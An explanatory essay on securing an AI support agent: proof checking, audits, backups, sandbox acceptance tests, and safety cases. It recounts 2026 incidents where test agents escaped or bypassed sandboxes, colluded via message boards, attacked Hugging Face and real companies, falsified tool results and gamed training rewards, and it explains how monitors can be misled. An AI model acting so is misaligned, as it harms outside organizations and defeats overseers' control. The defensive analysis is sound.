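*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the exported proof takes up 61.6 gigabytes and that the fastest checker checked it in three and a quarter minutes on 64 threads. The definition of the hypothesis fits on one line, though it relies on other definitions in Mathlib.

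Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, so Claude helped both produce the proof and check it. That would be a serious weakness if the only evidence were the agent's own report that the checks had passed. But Sutherland published the exported proof, the logs and instructions for repeating the checks, and other people ran their own checks.

### What a checked proof leaves to trust

The checker can be wrong. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a bug that could make its kernel, the part that checks proofs, accept any statement. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges that the recommended tool was affected too. Someone had already published a false disproof of a famous conjecture, produced with AI help, that exploited the bug. According to the developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the disproof also passed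 a slightly outdated version of the main independent checker, which had a different bug.

Using two checkers still helped, because a false proof had to exploit a separate bug in each. But the shop can't assume a hostile author will find only one bug. Two of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof also come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

People also have to make sure that the statement is the one they want. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance:

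for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*.

In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake would do little damage, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is worse, because the proof then passes and seems to show more than it does.

OpenAI's release of several hundred AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026 shows both the value of checking and its limits. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report that three proofs were withdrawn and 14 repaired within days, which they consider normal for frontier mathematics. None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code, according to Xena. Of the 290 results with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a reader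 who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed that the main theorem had been checked.

Checking the statement can itself take a lot of work. For a recent AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, about 5,600 lines contain the definitions that give the theorem its meaning. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the important definitions.

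At the shop, a person could specify that, for every delivery date, the returns calculator must give a deadline 30 days later. The agent would then have to supply a program and a proof that it meets this specification. This approach has become more realistic. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, reports that a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, to Lean and proved the code correct for every possible input.

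The agent shouldn't also write the statement, because it could choose one that its faulty program satisfies. In a mathematical example from Comparator's documentation, a task asks for a yes or no answer to a conjecture, together with a proof that the answer is equivalent to the conjecture. A solver can submit the conjecture itself as the answer, and the checker accepts the trivial proof. And if the shop's terms count the 30 days from the order date, a proof of the other statement would certify the wrong deadline.

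No such statement exists for the recall page, because "This charger is safe to use" depends on facts about the world that Lean cannot access.

### Checking work without a proof

The shop has no mechanical way to check whether most of the support agent's output is correct. It can use other checks, but each depends on something a hostile model might be able to undermine.

| Check | What it assumes | What a hostile model could do |
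|---|---|---|
| Tests | They cover the inputs that matter, and the code behaves the same in real use | Write code that fails only on untested inputs |
| Independent recomputation | The second calculation doesn't share the first one's mistake or its data | Corrupt data that both calculations use |
| A second model | It recognises the fault, and nothing in the work sways it | Write to persuade the reviewer, or cooperate with it if both are misaligned |
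| Random audit | The agent can't predict which items people will read, and they recognise a bad one | Produce very few bad items, or make them hard to recognise |

Tests often miss rare faults. Four years contain 1,461 dates, so a test of 40 random ones has a 2.7% chance of including 29 February. But the shop could easily test all 1,461. It could then publish the table of deadlines from that test instead of the program, so that none of the agent's code runs on the page. Publishing the table also protects the shop from a program that behaves well during testing and changes later.

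The shop needs to recompute the deadlines independently to know what they should be, and a spreadsheet is enough for that. For larger jobs, recomputing everything can take as much work as the original job. Some answers come with a certificate that takes less work to check. In *Formally Certifying the Vertex Set of a Polyhedron Faster than Informal Enumeration*, Strub (2026) checks a list of the corners of a many-sided shape this way, typically between 1.5 and more than 5 times faster than a leading program computes the list.

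A second model is the only automatic check in the table that can judge the recall page. According to Scientific American, combining several AIs that communicate with one another is a known way to reduce false proofs. This helps against honest mistakes, but communication also lets one persuasive error spread. The shop should therefore give the reviewing model the new page and the manufacturer's recall notice, but not the agent's explanation.

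A second model can save staff a lot of reading. Suppose 10 of 1,000 pages are wrong, and the model flags 80% of the wrong pages and 5% of the good ones. Staff then read about 58 flagged pages and find 8 of the 10 wrong ones. If they read 58 random pages instead, they would find 0.58 wrong pages on average.

These rates can't be relied on if the reviewing model is misaligned or an attacker has learned to persuade it, because it might then flag none of the pages that matter. The random sample is far less efficient, but no model can lower its odds of including those pages if people draw the sample outside the agent's reach. The shop can read both the flagged pages and a random sample of the rest.

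### How much a random audit catches

The formula for repeated attacks also applies to audits. If staff review each item with probability *q*, they review at least one of *k* bad items with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*. With a 5% audit, this gives:

| Bad items | Chance of reviewing at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 60 | 95% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

A 5% audit is therefore good at finding repeated mistakes but very poor at finding single disasters. If the agent makes the same mistake in sixty replies, staff will almost certainly read one of them. If it writes one dangerous page, there is a 95% chance that nobody reads it before it goes out. Even when a fault repeats, staff first see it, on average, in the twentieth bad item, after 19 have already gone through.

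The reviewer also has to recognise the fault. If staff notice 60% of the bad items they read, the effective rate falls from 5% to 3%. The chance of catching at least one of 60 bad items is then 84%, and it takes 99 bad items to bring that chance back to 95%.

It makes sense to spend reading time where a single mistake would be intolerable. Suppose staff can read 50 of 1,000 items, and 30 of the 1,000 concern product safety. If they read all 30 and pick 20 of the other 970 at random, they are sure to read any bad safety page, while a bad item elsewhere has about a 2% chance of review. The shop's own software should do the sorting, for instance by matching pages against the list of recalled products, because if the agent did it, a misaligned model could file the charger page under "delivery".

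Staff should draw the sample only after the agent has handed in the work and can no longer change it. An agent that knew nobody reads Sunday's work, for example, could save its bad items for Sunday.

### Making mistakes reversible

Some bad work will get past all these checks, so the shop should make as much of it as possible easy to undo. With a staged release, it can show a new page to 1% of visitors first. If the page gets 10,000 visitors a day, 100 see the new version on the first day. If each has a 2% chance of reporting a fault, the shop has an 87% chance of at least one report before everyone else sees the page.

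A staged release works for faults that people notice quickly, such as a broken form. The fault in the returns calculator would stay hidden until the next 29 February, in 2028, and the first report of a problem with the charger might be of a fire. A staged release also doesn't protect against code that misbehaves only after the release is complete.

A delay can turn a check that only reports damage into one that prevents it. If the payment service holds overnight refunds until 9 a.m. and the shop's nightly auditor finishes by 8, the shop can cancel a payment that nobody approved. KAIROS also delays effects, but a simple timer is enough here. The shop can likewise hide files that the agent deletes and erase them only after 30 days. A delay helps only if a person or program checks the agent's work before it ends.

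For changes to stored data, the last resort is a backup that the agent can't delete. The host should make the copies on its own schedule and keep them under an account that the agent can't use. If the agent made the copies, it could save damaged ones or overwrite the good ones. The repository keeps old versions of the help pages, but some repository permissions let a user rewrite that history, so the server has to refuse the agent's requests to rewrite it.

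The copies also have to go back far enough. If the shop keeps 30 days of backups and discovers a fault after 45, every copy contains the fault. Keeping one copy from each month for a year costs little and covers most faults that are discovered late. Staff should practise restoring a copy on an isolated machine, because even an old backup may contain scripts that the agent wrote.

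## Testing the boundary, and how it failed in 2026

The shop now has a virtual machine, a credential broker, a refund tool, a log and a stop command. These protect it only if they work as designed. An acceptance test is a trial a system must pass before its owner relies on it.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, each found that agents had acted against outside organizations during security tests. The tests measured how well models could hack, so the models ran without some of the safeguards in their public versions. A different requirement failed in each case.

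### Properties that a test can disprove

"The agent runs in a sandbox" is hard to test, because nothing in the sentence says what would make it false. A testable sentence names an action, the place someone attempts it from, and the result that counts as a failure. The shop might start with these:

| Property | How to try to break it | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| A program with full control of the agent's virtual machine can't send anything to an unapproved address | Connect directly to a test server that the shop owns, then ask every reachable service to contact it | The test server records a visit |
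| No session can read what another session wrote | Leave a random phrase everywhere one session can write, then search for it from another | The phrase turns up |
| The refund tool never pays more than €50 without an approval | Send it a request for €50.01 directly, with no model involved | The payment service's test account receives the request |
| The stop command ends all refunds within a minute | Run a script that keeps requesting refunds, then give the command | A refund arrives after the minute is up |

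The tester plays the adversary in all four, so the results don't depend on how the model happens to behave that day.

A test that finds nothing may be broken. If the script has a typo in the test server's address, the connection fails and the boundary looks sealed. The shop should also run the script from a machine that has internet access, where it ought to succeed.

### The acceptance procedure

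In August 2026, Anthropic set out practices for organizations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Combined with OpenAI's advice on repeating tests, they give the shop a procedure:

1. Before every run, check the configuration and try each forbidden action with a script.
2. Confirm that the agent can finish its task without leaving the boundary.
3. Have the model look for weaknesses, first by reading the configuration and then by trying to get out. Tell it to stop and report if it succeeds. People should watch closely, and the trial should have no internet access and ideally take place inside a second sandbox.
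4. During real work, compare the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic with a written scope, and end the run if the agent leaves it.
5. Repeat the tests after every change.

The second sandbox limits the damage if the model gets out of the first, and it can also produce evidence that doesn't come from the model. If the model reports a way out, the shop can reproduce it and close it. The shop learns much less when the model reports nothing, because a misaligned model could find a way out and not report it. The outer sandbox's logs might still record the attempt.

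The trial also has to last long enough. OpenAI found that the longer agents could work on a task, the more likely they were to probe their sandbox, so a ten-minute trial is poor evidence about an agent that works all night.

Step 2 matters for safety because impossible tasks turned out to be dangerous. In the test behind OpenAI's incident, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model. When agents began exchanging messages without permission, those tasks made up 93% of the ones they discussed. Per task, agents discussed the unsolved ones about 47 times as often as the others.

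A support agent will also face impossible tasks, for instance when a customer insists on a refund tonight but the payment service is down. The shop can't prevent this, so it should include such a ticket in the supervised trial and record what the agent tries. Anthropic's pre-release tests now include a security exercise with no permitted solution.

Anthropic also asks testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If the environment turns out to be connected, the instruction still applies, but the claim is false and may mislead the model. An adversary could ignore either wording, but the shop can easily use the clearer one.

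The last step matters because systems change. OpenAI warns that gaps often appear through human error, or through several unrelated changes over days or weeks. Suppose each change has one chance in 1,000 of opening a hole, and the shop makes 50 changes a week. Over a year of 2,600 changes, the chance of at least one hole is

1 − 0.999^2600 ≈ 93%.

These numbers are invented, but even a small risk per change would make a test from last January nearly worthless by December.

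OpenAI recommends that organizations continuously use their own AI agents to try to break the most important security properties. It is still building the tools for this, and people on its existing security teams are helping with the first assessments. It is also adding automatic probes and decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them.

### OpenAI: a route through a shared service

OpenAI's agents got out through the internal package service described earlier. They were trying to score well on their tests, mostly by cheating. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, to look for useful material.

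| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | One tried to reach the internet through the package service and failed | |
| 12–13 May | Several began leaving each other messages in the service, using access OpenAI had given them | |
| 26 May | Some reached the internet through the service | Around this time, an internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access |
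| 26 June | Some gained administrator rights over the service | After an alert the next day, responders advised that the test could continue |
| 4–5 July | Their heavy traffic brought the service down | OpenAI found the takeover, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8 July | Some reached the internet again, through a different flaw | |
| 11–13 July | Hundreds took part in breaking into Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July |
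| 19 July | Some took over parts of OpenAI's research network | An alert led OpenAI to stop the tests. It connected the two cases on 20 July and disclosed them the next day |

Complete mediation had failed, although OpenAI's network controls did work on the traffic that reached them. On 9 July, an agent that had already taken control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to connect to the internet directly, and the controls blocked it. The agent then went through the package service, where the controls didn't stop it.

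The repairs in early July closed the flaw that the agents had used, limited the requests they could make, and removed a shared credential. But the service still offered a route to the internet, and agents found another flaw within about a day of the restart. The repaired service would have passed a test that repeated the old attack. OpenAI needed to ensure that no request from an agent could cause traffic to an unapproved address, and it could hardly guarantee that while a large, complicated service sat between the agents and the internet.

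Anderson's requirement that nobody can tamper with the monitor was not met either. On 19 July, agents used credentials they had taken to create new public entry points into OpenAI's cloud network, which could have exposed part of the company's internal systems.

The alert that stopped the tests came 54 days after the first known success in reaching the internet through the service. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. In early July, the leaders responsible for incidents didn't yet understand the significance of the agents' messages to each other. OpenAI says that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI made that estimate in hindsight, and it still depends on the models reasoning openly.

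*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

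The findings by Wijk and colleagues also make OpenAI's account of its logs, described earlier, less reassuring. The investigators found falsified tool results in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. These falsifications were all small, obvious tests, and the transcripts also recorded the agents setting them up, but the investigators couldn't rule out subtler cases.

### Anthropic: a connection nobody had checked

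OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By 24 July, it had identified three incidents involving six runs. It published its findings on 30 July.

The tests used environments built by Irregular, an outside partner. Anthropic's prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left a connection open. Claude attacked real organizations while trying to complete exercises about fictional ones. In four runs, it broke into the same company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, 15 outside systems ran harmful software that Claude had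 published. Neither of the two organizations that Anthropic initially reached had noticed anything.

The assumed boundary was absent. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* includes a correction that, according to Anthropic, the models did not "escape" their environment. The distinction affects the remedy, because a stronger virtual machine doesn't help if its network connection is open.

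Reading transcripts afterwards is a slow way to find such a fault. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had a 4% chance of seeing at least one of the six, and would have needed to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance. One attempt to connect from inside the environment before the first run could have revealed the problem.

Even the full review missed an incident. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found some that its first search had overlooked, including a fourth incident, from January, with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had selected for signs of internet access. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

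Monitoring during the runs might have caught the attacks sooner. *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher at Aikido Security, called the apparent lack of such monitoring concerning. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests live, but for most it had only run automatic reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

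### The UK AI Security Institute: access on purpose

AISI gave its agents internet access because it wanted to measure what the models could do under conditions like those a skilled human attacker would have, and because the agents needed to download tools. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the intended scope, taking 19 unsanctioned actions between 25 and 28 July.

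Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs, which is still compatible with a true rate of almost 7% at 95% confidence.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but says harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

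On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. The response was much faster than in the other two cases, but it still came up to three days after the first action.

Only the models' own conduct protected the public from them. AISI hadn't even told them which uses of the internet were off limits, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. It had accepted the risk with earlier models and admits that it didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved.

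AISI will now require a justification for internet access in each test and is adding detailed network controls and live monitoring. It says good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people relied on | Network controls would stop unapproved traffic | The partner's environment had no internet connection | The models would use the internet only as intended |
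| What was wrong | A shared service offered a way around the controls | The connection was open | Nothing outside the models enforced the limit |
| Scale | About 700 agents joined the main attack | Seven runs across four incidents | 10 of 122 runs |
| Longest delay before detection | 54 days from the first known internet access through the service | About seven months, for the January incident | About three days |
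| What would have revealed it | A map of indirect routes, followed by a skilled attack on the package service | One attempt to connect from inside | Writing down the property and asking what enforces it |

OpenAI's fault was the hardest to find by testing. The agents got through by exploiting flaws, some of them previously unknown, so a simple test script might well have missed them. When a service has a connection the agent must never use, removing that connection is safer than continuing to test whether the service keeps the agent from using it.

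### What held

Before these disclosures, Anthropic had found gVisor, seccomp (a Linux feature that restricts a program's system calls) and its hypervisor to be dependable, but not its own allowlist proxy.

After the incidents, Anthropic used automated monitors to search transcripts from recent internal tests of unreleased models. In the tests that ran in its own sandbox, it found no case of a model breaking the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. Models had exploited various configuration mistakes, but none of these led to a compromise outside the sandbox. This is encouraging, though the monitors may have missed something, and newer models may be able to break the boundary.

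OpenAI's experience was worse. On 9 July, two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. On 19 July, agents took over an underlying host through a publicly known flaw in its operating system. The advice to check custom-built parts first still seems sensible, but the shop also has to install security updates promptly and plan for standard software to fail.

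AISI's virtual machines kept the agents away from its other systems. But no agent tried to break out, so the incident provides little evidence of how strong those machines are.

### Operational failure or alignment failure

In July, Anthropic judged its three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Its prompts had given the models false information, and security exercises often include realistic details, so a model could arguably have mistaken a real company for part of the simulation. Anthropic also noted that its newest model stopped once it recognized its target was real.

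By September, Anthropic had changed its explanation. It now attributes the behavior to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to the model's recklessness in pursuing its task. Anthropic says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had said.

The new assessment relies partly on experiments in which researchers restarted a model from a point in the original transcript and changed the evidence in front of it:

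- **Mythos 5** acknowledged possible harm more often when the evidence for a real internet was clearer, but it behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- **Opus 4.7** had recognized that its target was a real company and assumed that the exercise included it. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, it went ahead much less often.
- **The internal research model**, which had stopped by itself in the original run, continued the attack in most of the repeats.

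The last result undermines the most hopeful observation from July, since the model may have decided to stop by luck. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took these actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the 30% may not carry over to real systems.

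The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* favors the operational reading. It attributes the four incidents to a problem in the supply chain for tests rather than four separate model failures, because all of them happened in environments from the same partner. A supply-chain problem explains why the connection was open, but not why one model kept going after recognizing a real company.

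OpenAI describes its case as misaligned behavior in a rare combination of circumstances: impossible tasks, very persistent models, and messages that drew other agents in. It also found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating and probing, and that both became more common over some of the training runs involved. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and harness from its public products reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. If models had compromised infrastructure in half of all runs before, a hundredfold reduction would still leave five such runs in every thousand.

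The independent investigation makes it hard to explain OpenAI's incident as a misunderstanding. Agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One declined to take part, but over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main phase joined in. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

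The investigators had only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read the transcripts. They couldn't rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could redact private information, though the investigators took no payment and flagged the important redactions. The investigation didn't cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, so the report is useful evidence about the agents' conduct but can't establish whether the boundary was adequate.

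AISI is less certain about its own case. AISI's choices made the behavior possible, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the agent believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. But agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that their actions were real.

Both readings can be true of the same incident. Anthropic believes that isolation would have prevented all four of its cases, and a model that stopped on reaching a real company would also have prevented much of the harm. For someone building the boundary, fixing the operational fault comes first, because they can test whether a connection is closed, but nobody yet has a way to confirm that a model will always stop.

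The shop should treat the model itself as a possible adversary, even if nobody has shown that it has secret aims. No outsider hijacked these agents, and Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond their assigned tasks. An ordinary task was enough to make them act against other people's systems.

A model's mistaken reasoning can also mislead the software that monitors it. Anthropic tested its new monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. The monitors that block actions live caught the behavior reliably, but those that review reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

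## Arguing that a deployment is safe when the model may not be

Before the support agent goes live, someone at the shop has to decide whether its limits, tests and backups are good enough. A safety case is a written argument, based on evidence, that a deployment is acceptably safe. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation already use safety cases, and *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) explains how developers could write them for AI. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in 2024 and has since built templates on that work.

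A safety case must explain why passing a set of tests makes the deployment safe, so a list of passed tests is not enough. In the approach of Clymer and colleagues, the developer first describes the whole system and its setting. The developer then lists the outcomes it must prevent, justifies its assumptions about the setting, and divides the system into parts. Finally, it argues that no part is likely to cause one of those outcomes by itself, and that the parts are unlikely to cause one together.

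The last step catches harms that people miss when they examine each part separately. Suppose the support agent reads tickets but can't edit build scripts, while a second agent edits build scripts but never reads tickets. If the second agent reads the first one's notes, an instruction planted in a ticket can still end up in a build script.

### Four kinds of argument

An inability argument is the claim that the model couldn't cause a particular harm even without safeguards. Testers work out how someone could cause the harm with the model's help, then test the model on the tasks it would have to do. If it fails them even after training on worked examples, it probably can't cause the harm. The testers also have to show that this training brings out everything the model can do, that the model won't gain the ability during the deployment, and that attackers won't think of much better strategies.

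A control argument is an argument that the measures around a model prevent it from causing a given harm. Testers support it by assuming that the model and its users will try the best strategy available to them, and showing that this strategy fails.

A trustworthiness argument accepts that the model could do the harm but claims that it won't. It needs evidence that the model behaves well in a wide variety of tests, and a reason to expect the same in real use. Rare inputs make this difficult. If one ticket in 100,000 makes a model misbehave badly, a test with 10,000 tickets has a 9.5% chance of including such a ticket, but a company that handles a million tickets will almost certainly receive one.

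Clymer and colleagues add deference, in which people rely on a trusted AI adviser's judgement that another system is safe. They expect developers to rely mostly on inability at first, then control, then trustworthiness, and eventually deference, as models become more powerful.

| Argument | What it loses if the model is misaligned | What it loses as the model grows more capable |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | Confidence in the test results, since the model may fail on purpose | Its central claim, once the model can do the tasks |
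| Control | Any measure that relies on a misaligned model's good conduct | Confidence that the testers can think of every strategy the model can |
| Trustworthiness | Its central claim, and much of the value of good test results | Confidence that the model can't tell a test from real use |
| Deference | The adviser's honesty, if the adviser is misaligned too | People's ability to check the adviser's reasoning |

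Misalignment weakens a control argument less than other safety arguments because a control argument already assumes the model is hostile. Control arguments are especially strong when they rest on an architectural guarantee. Testers ordinarily have to show that the particular model isn't capable enough to get around the safety measures, but with an architectural guarantee, no model output can get around them as long as the trusted base works as assumed. The model's abilities then matter only if they help it break the base, so most of the safety case should be about the base.

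### A safety case for refunds

The shop could start with the narrow claim that, until 28 February 2027, the agent can't pay out more than €2,000 in any 24 hours without a person's approval, whatever the model outputs. The argument is that only the refund tool can pay, that the tool stops at the limit, and that the agent can't change the tool.

| Assumption | Evidence | Owner | What voids it |
|---|---|---|---|
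| Only the refund tool can make the payment service pay | A search for keys in the agent's environment, and a nightly attempt to pay from there directly | Security lead | A key turns up there, or another program gains the right to pay |
| The tool counts every refund, even if requests arrive together or a confirmation goes missing | A test that sends 100 requests at once and cuts some of the connections | The tool's developer | Any change to the tool or to the payment service's interface |
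| The agent can't change the tool, its limit or its count | Attempts to do so with full control of the virtual machine | System administrator | A change to the boundary, or news of a flaw in its software |
| The payment service pays only what the tool requests | A nightly comparison of their two lists | Accountant | The lists disagree, or a night passes without a comparison |
| The shop can afford to lose €2,000 a day until someone stops the agent | The accounts, and a monthly drill with the stop command | Managing director | Cash reserves fall below €10,000, or nobody is on call |

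The claim covers any 24-hour period because a count that reset at midnight would allow twice as much around the reset, as with the hourly limit described earlier. Because the case has an end date, the shop has to review it even if nothing seems to have gone wrong. Each owner needs the authority to switch off the refund tool when an assumption fails, and the agent can keep answering questions while the owner investigates.

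The claim also does not depend on anyone noticing a problem quickly. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, cites a case at OpenAI in which monitoring flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. At one €50 refund every three minutes, a 168-minute delay would cost the shop €2,800, so the daily limit would have stopped the refunds before the staff did.

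A safety case that does rely on monitoring needs more assumptions. Rein argues that people who treat an agent as a possible adversary should treat its transcripts and reasoning as untrusted input, and the systems that record and display them as security-critical. At the shop, that includes the program staff use to read the logs. If text from the agent could make that program hide a line, staff could miss the refund even with a complete log.

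The shop can roughly estimate the risk that its argument fails. If each of the five assumptions has a 1% chance of failing before the end of February, the chance that at least one fails is at most 5%, whether or not the failures are related. That may be acceptable when a failure would probably cost a few thousand euros. Clymer and colleagues recommend lower thresholds for worse outcomes and give 0.1% as an example for a catastrophe.

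They also recommend that someone prepare a "risk case", an argument that the system is unsafe. A developer who didn't build the refund tool could spend a day writing down how they would get €2,001 out of it.

This argument covers only one kind of harm. The database's own checks could support a second claim, that customers never see each other's orders. But no boundary can support the claim that the agent gives safe advice about a recalled charger. The shop needs evidence that the model usually gives correct advice, and staff who read every reply and page about product safety. Its full safety case therefore includes a trustworthiness argument, and the shop should say so in writing so that nobody assumes the refund limit also makes the advice safe.

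### METR's review of Anthropic's case

Anthropic makes a much larger argument of this kind about its own models in the misalignment section of its August 2026 *Risk Report*, which has eight main claims. One, about inability, is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide from their testers. Several concern trustworthiness, including a claim that unknown, severe misalignment across a model's behaviour is very unlikely. Others concern control. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which is a small step towards deference.

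The control claims are weakest for the most dangerous kind of model, one whose misalignment is pervasive and unknown to Anthropic. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm "likely to be mitigated" if it knows about the misalignment or if the misalignment appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated if the misalignment is unknown and pervasive. Anthropic therefore relies heavily on the claim that it hasn't built such a model.

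In October, METR published an outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was probably low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on confidence that safeguards or alignment training would prevent the harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

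This agreement is less reassuring than it sounds, because the argument from inability weakens as models improve. Inability was already hard to establish in June, when Mythos 5, one of the models in the August report, was run on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and METR (2026) couldn't find an upper limit to its abilities. METR had to rely partly on trends and on information from Anthropic to conclude that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Automating such projects is different from causing a catastrophe, but showing that a model is unable to do either requires an upper limit on its abilities.

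METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a similar result on a different risk, that AI could dangerously speed up AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic has also raised its own risk rating. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic considered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 very low but not negligible. ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" in August 2026. It also changed an earlier rating for chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in a classifier. Listing the events that would void an assumption helps only if someone runs tests that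 would detect them.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues didn't change any conclusions while Anthropic was reviewing their text. METR had much more non-public data for the November review.

Cotra (2026) argues more broadly, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that companies don't usually make structured, standardized safety claims that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. Anthropic's numbered claims provide some structure, but it would be hard to prove that harm was not "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The shop's claim is far more modest, and one day's payments over €2,000 would disprove it.

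### For and against relying on architecture

The case for architecture is that a boundary works regardless of why the agent misbehaves, and that people can inspect it. Nobody can find a part of a model that guarantees honesty in the way that a developer can find the line of code that enforces the refund limit.

Training can fail for ordinary engineering reasons too. In August, Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured software had caused some training runs to reward or penalise the model's written reasoning. Anthropic tries hard to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide what it is thinking. During a month-long freeze starting in April, it flagged problems in more than 10% of its training environments. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. A company that relies on alignment instead of architecture still has to trust a large and complicated system,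 and it can't easily test the result.

To test how much such faults matter, Anthropic also deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which the model could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own reward. None of the publicly available models that Anthropic tested misbehaved to the same degree. This is good evidence that careful training reduces dangerous behaviour, but it can't rule out other faults in the production models.

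The main objection to relying on architecture is still that capable models will find flaws in the trusted base, as OpenAI's agents did. Anthropic now has its unreleased models try to escape its virtual machines so that its engineers can fix the weaknesses the models find. Neither this testing nor a small trusted base shows that no flaws remain, so the shop also needs a second layer that doesn't share the first one's flaws.

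Another objection is that useful agents need broad access. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a trade-off between giving an agent more access to improve its performance and restricting it to what the task requires. The shop can easily narrow its agent's access because the agent's duties hardly change and staff can handle unusual requests.

Narrowing access is much harder for a company whose agents work throughout its systems. Anthropic cut the number of accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data as part of a wider security effort that began in April. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused work on most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the criteria for returning to their normal work. So a company can narrow access even at that scale, but its competitors may not be willing to reassign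 engineers and delay features to do it.

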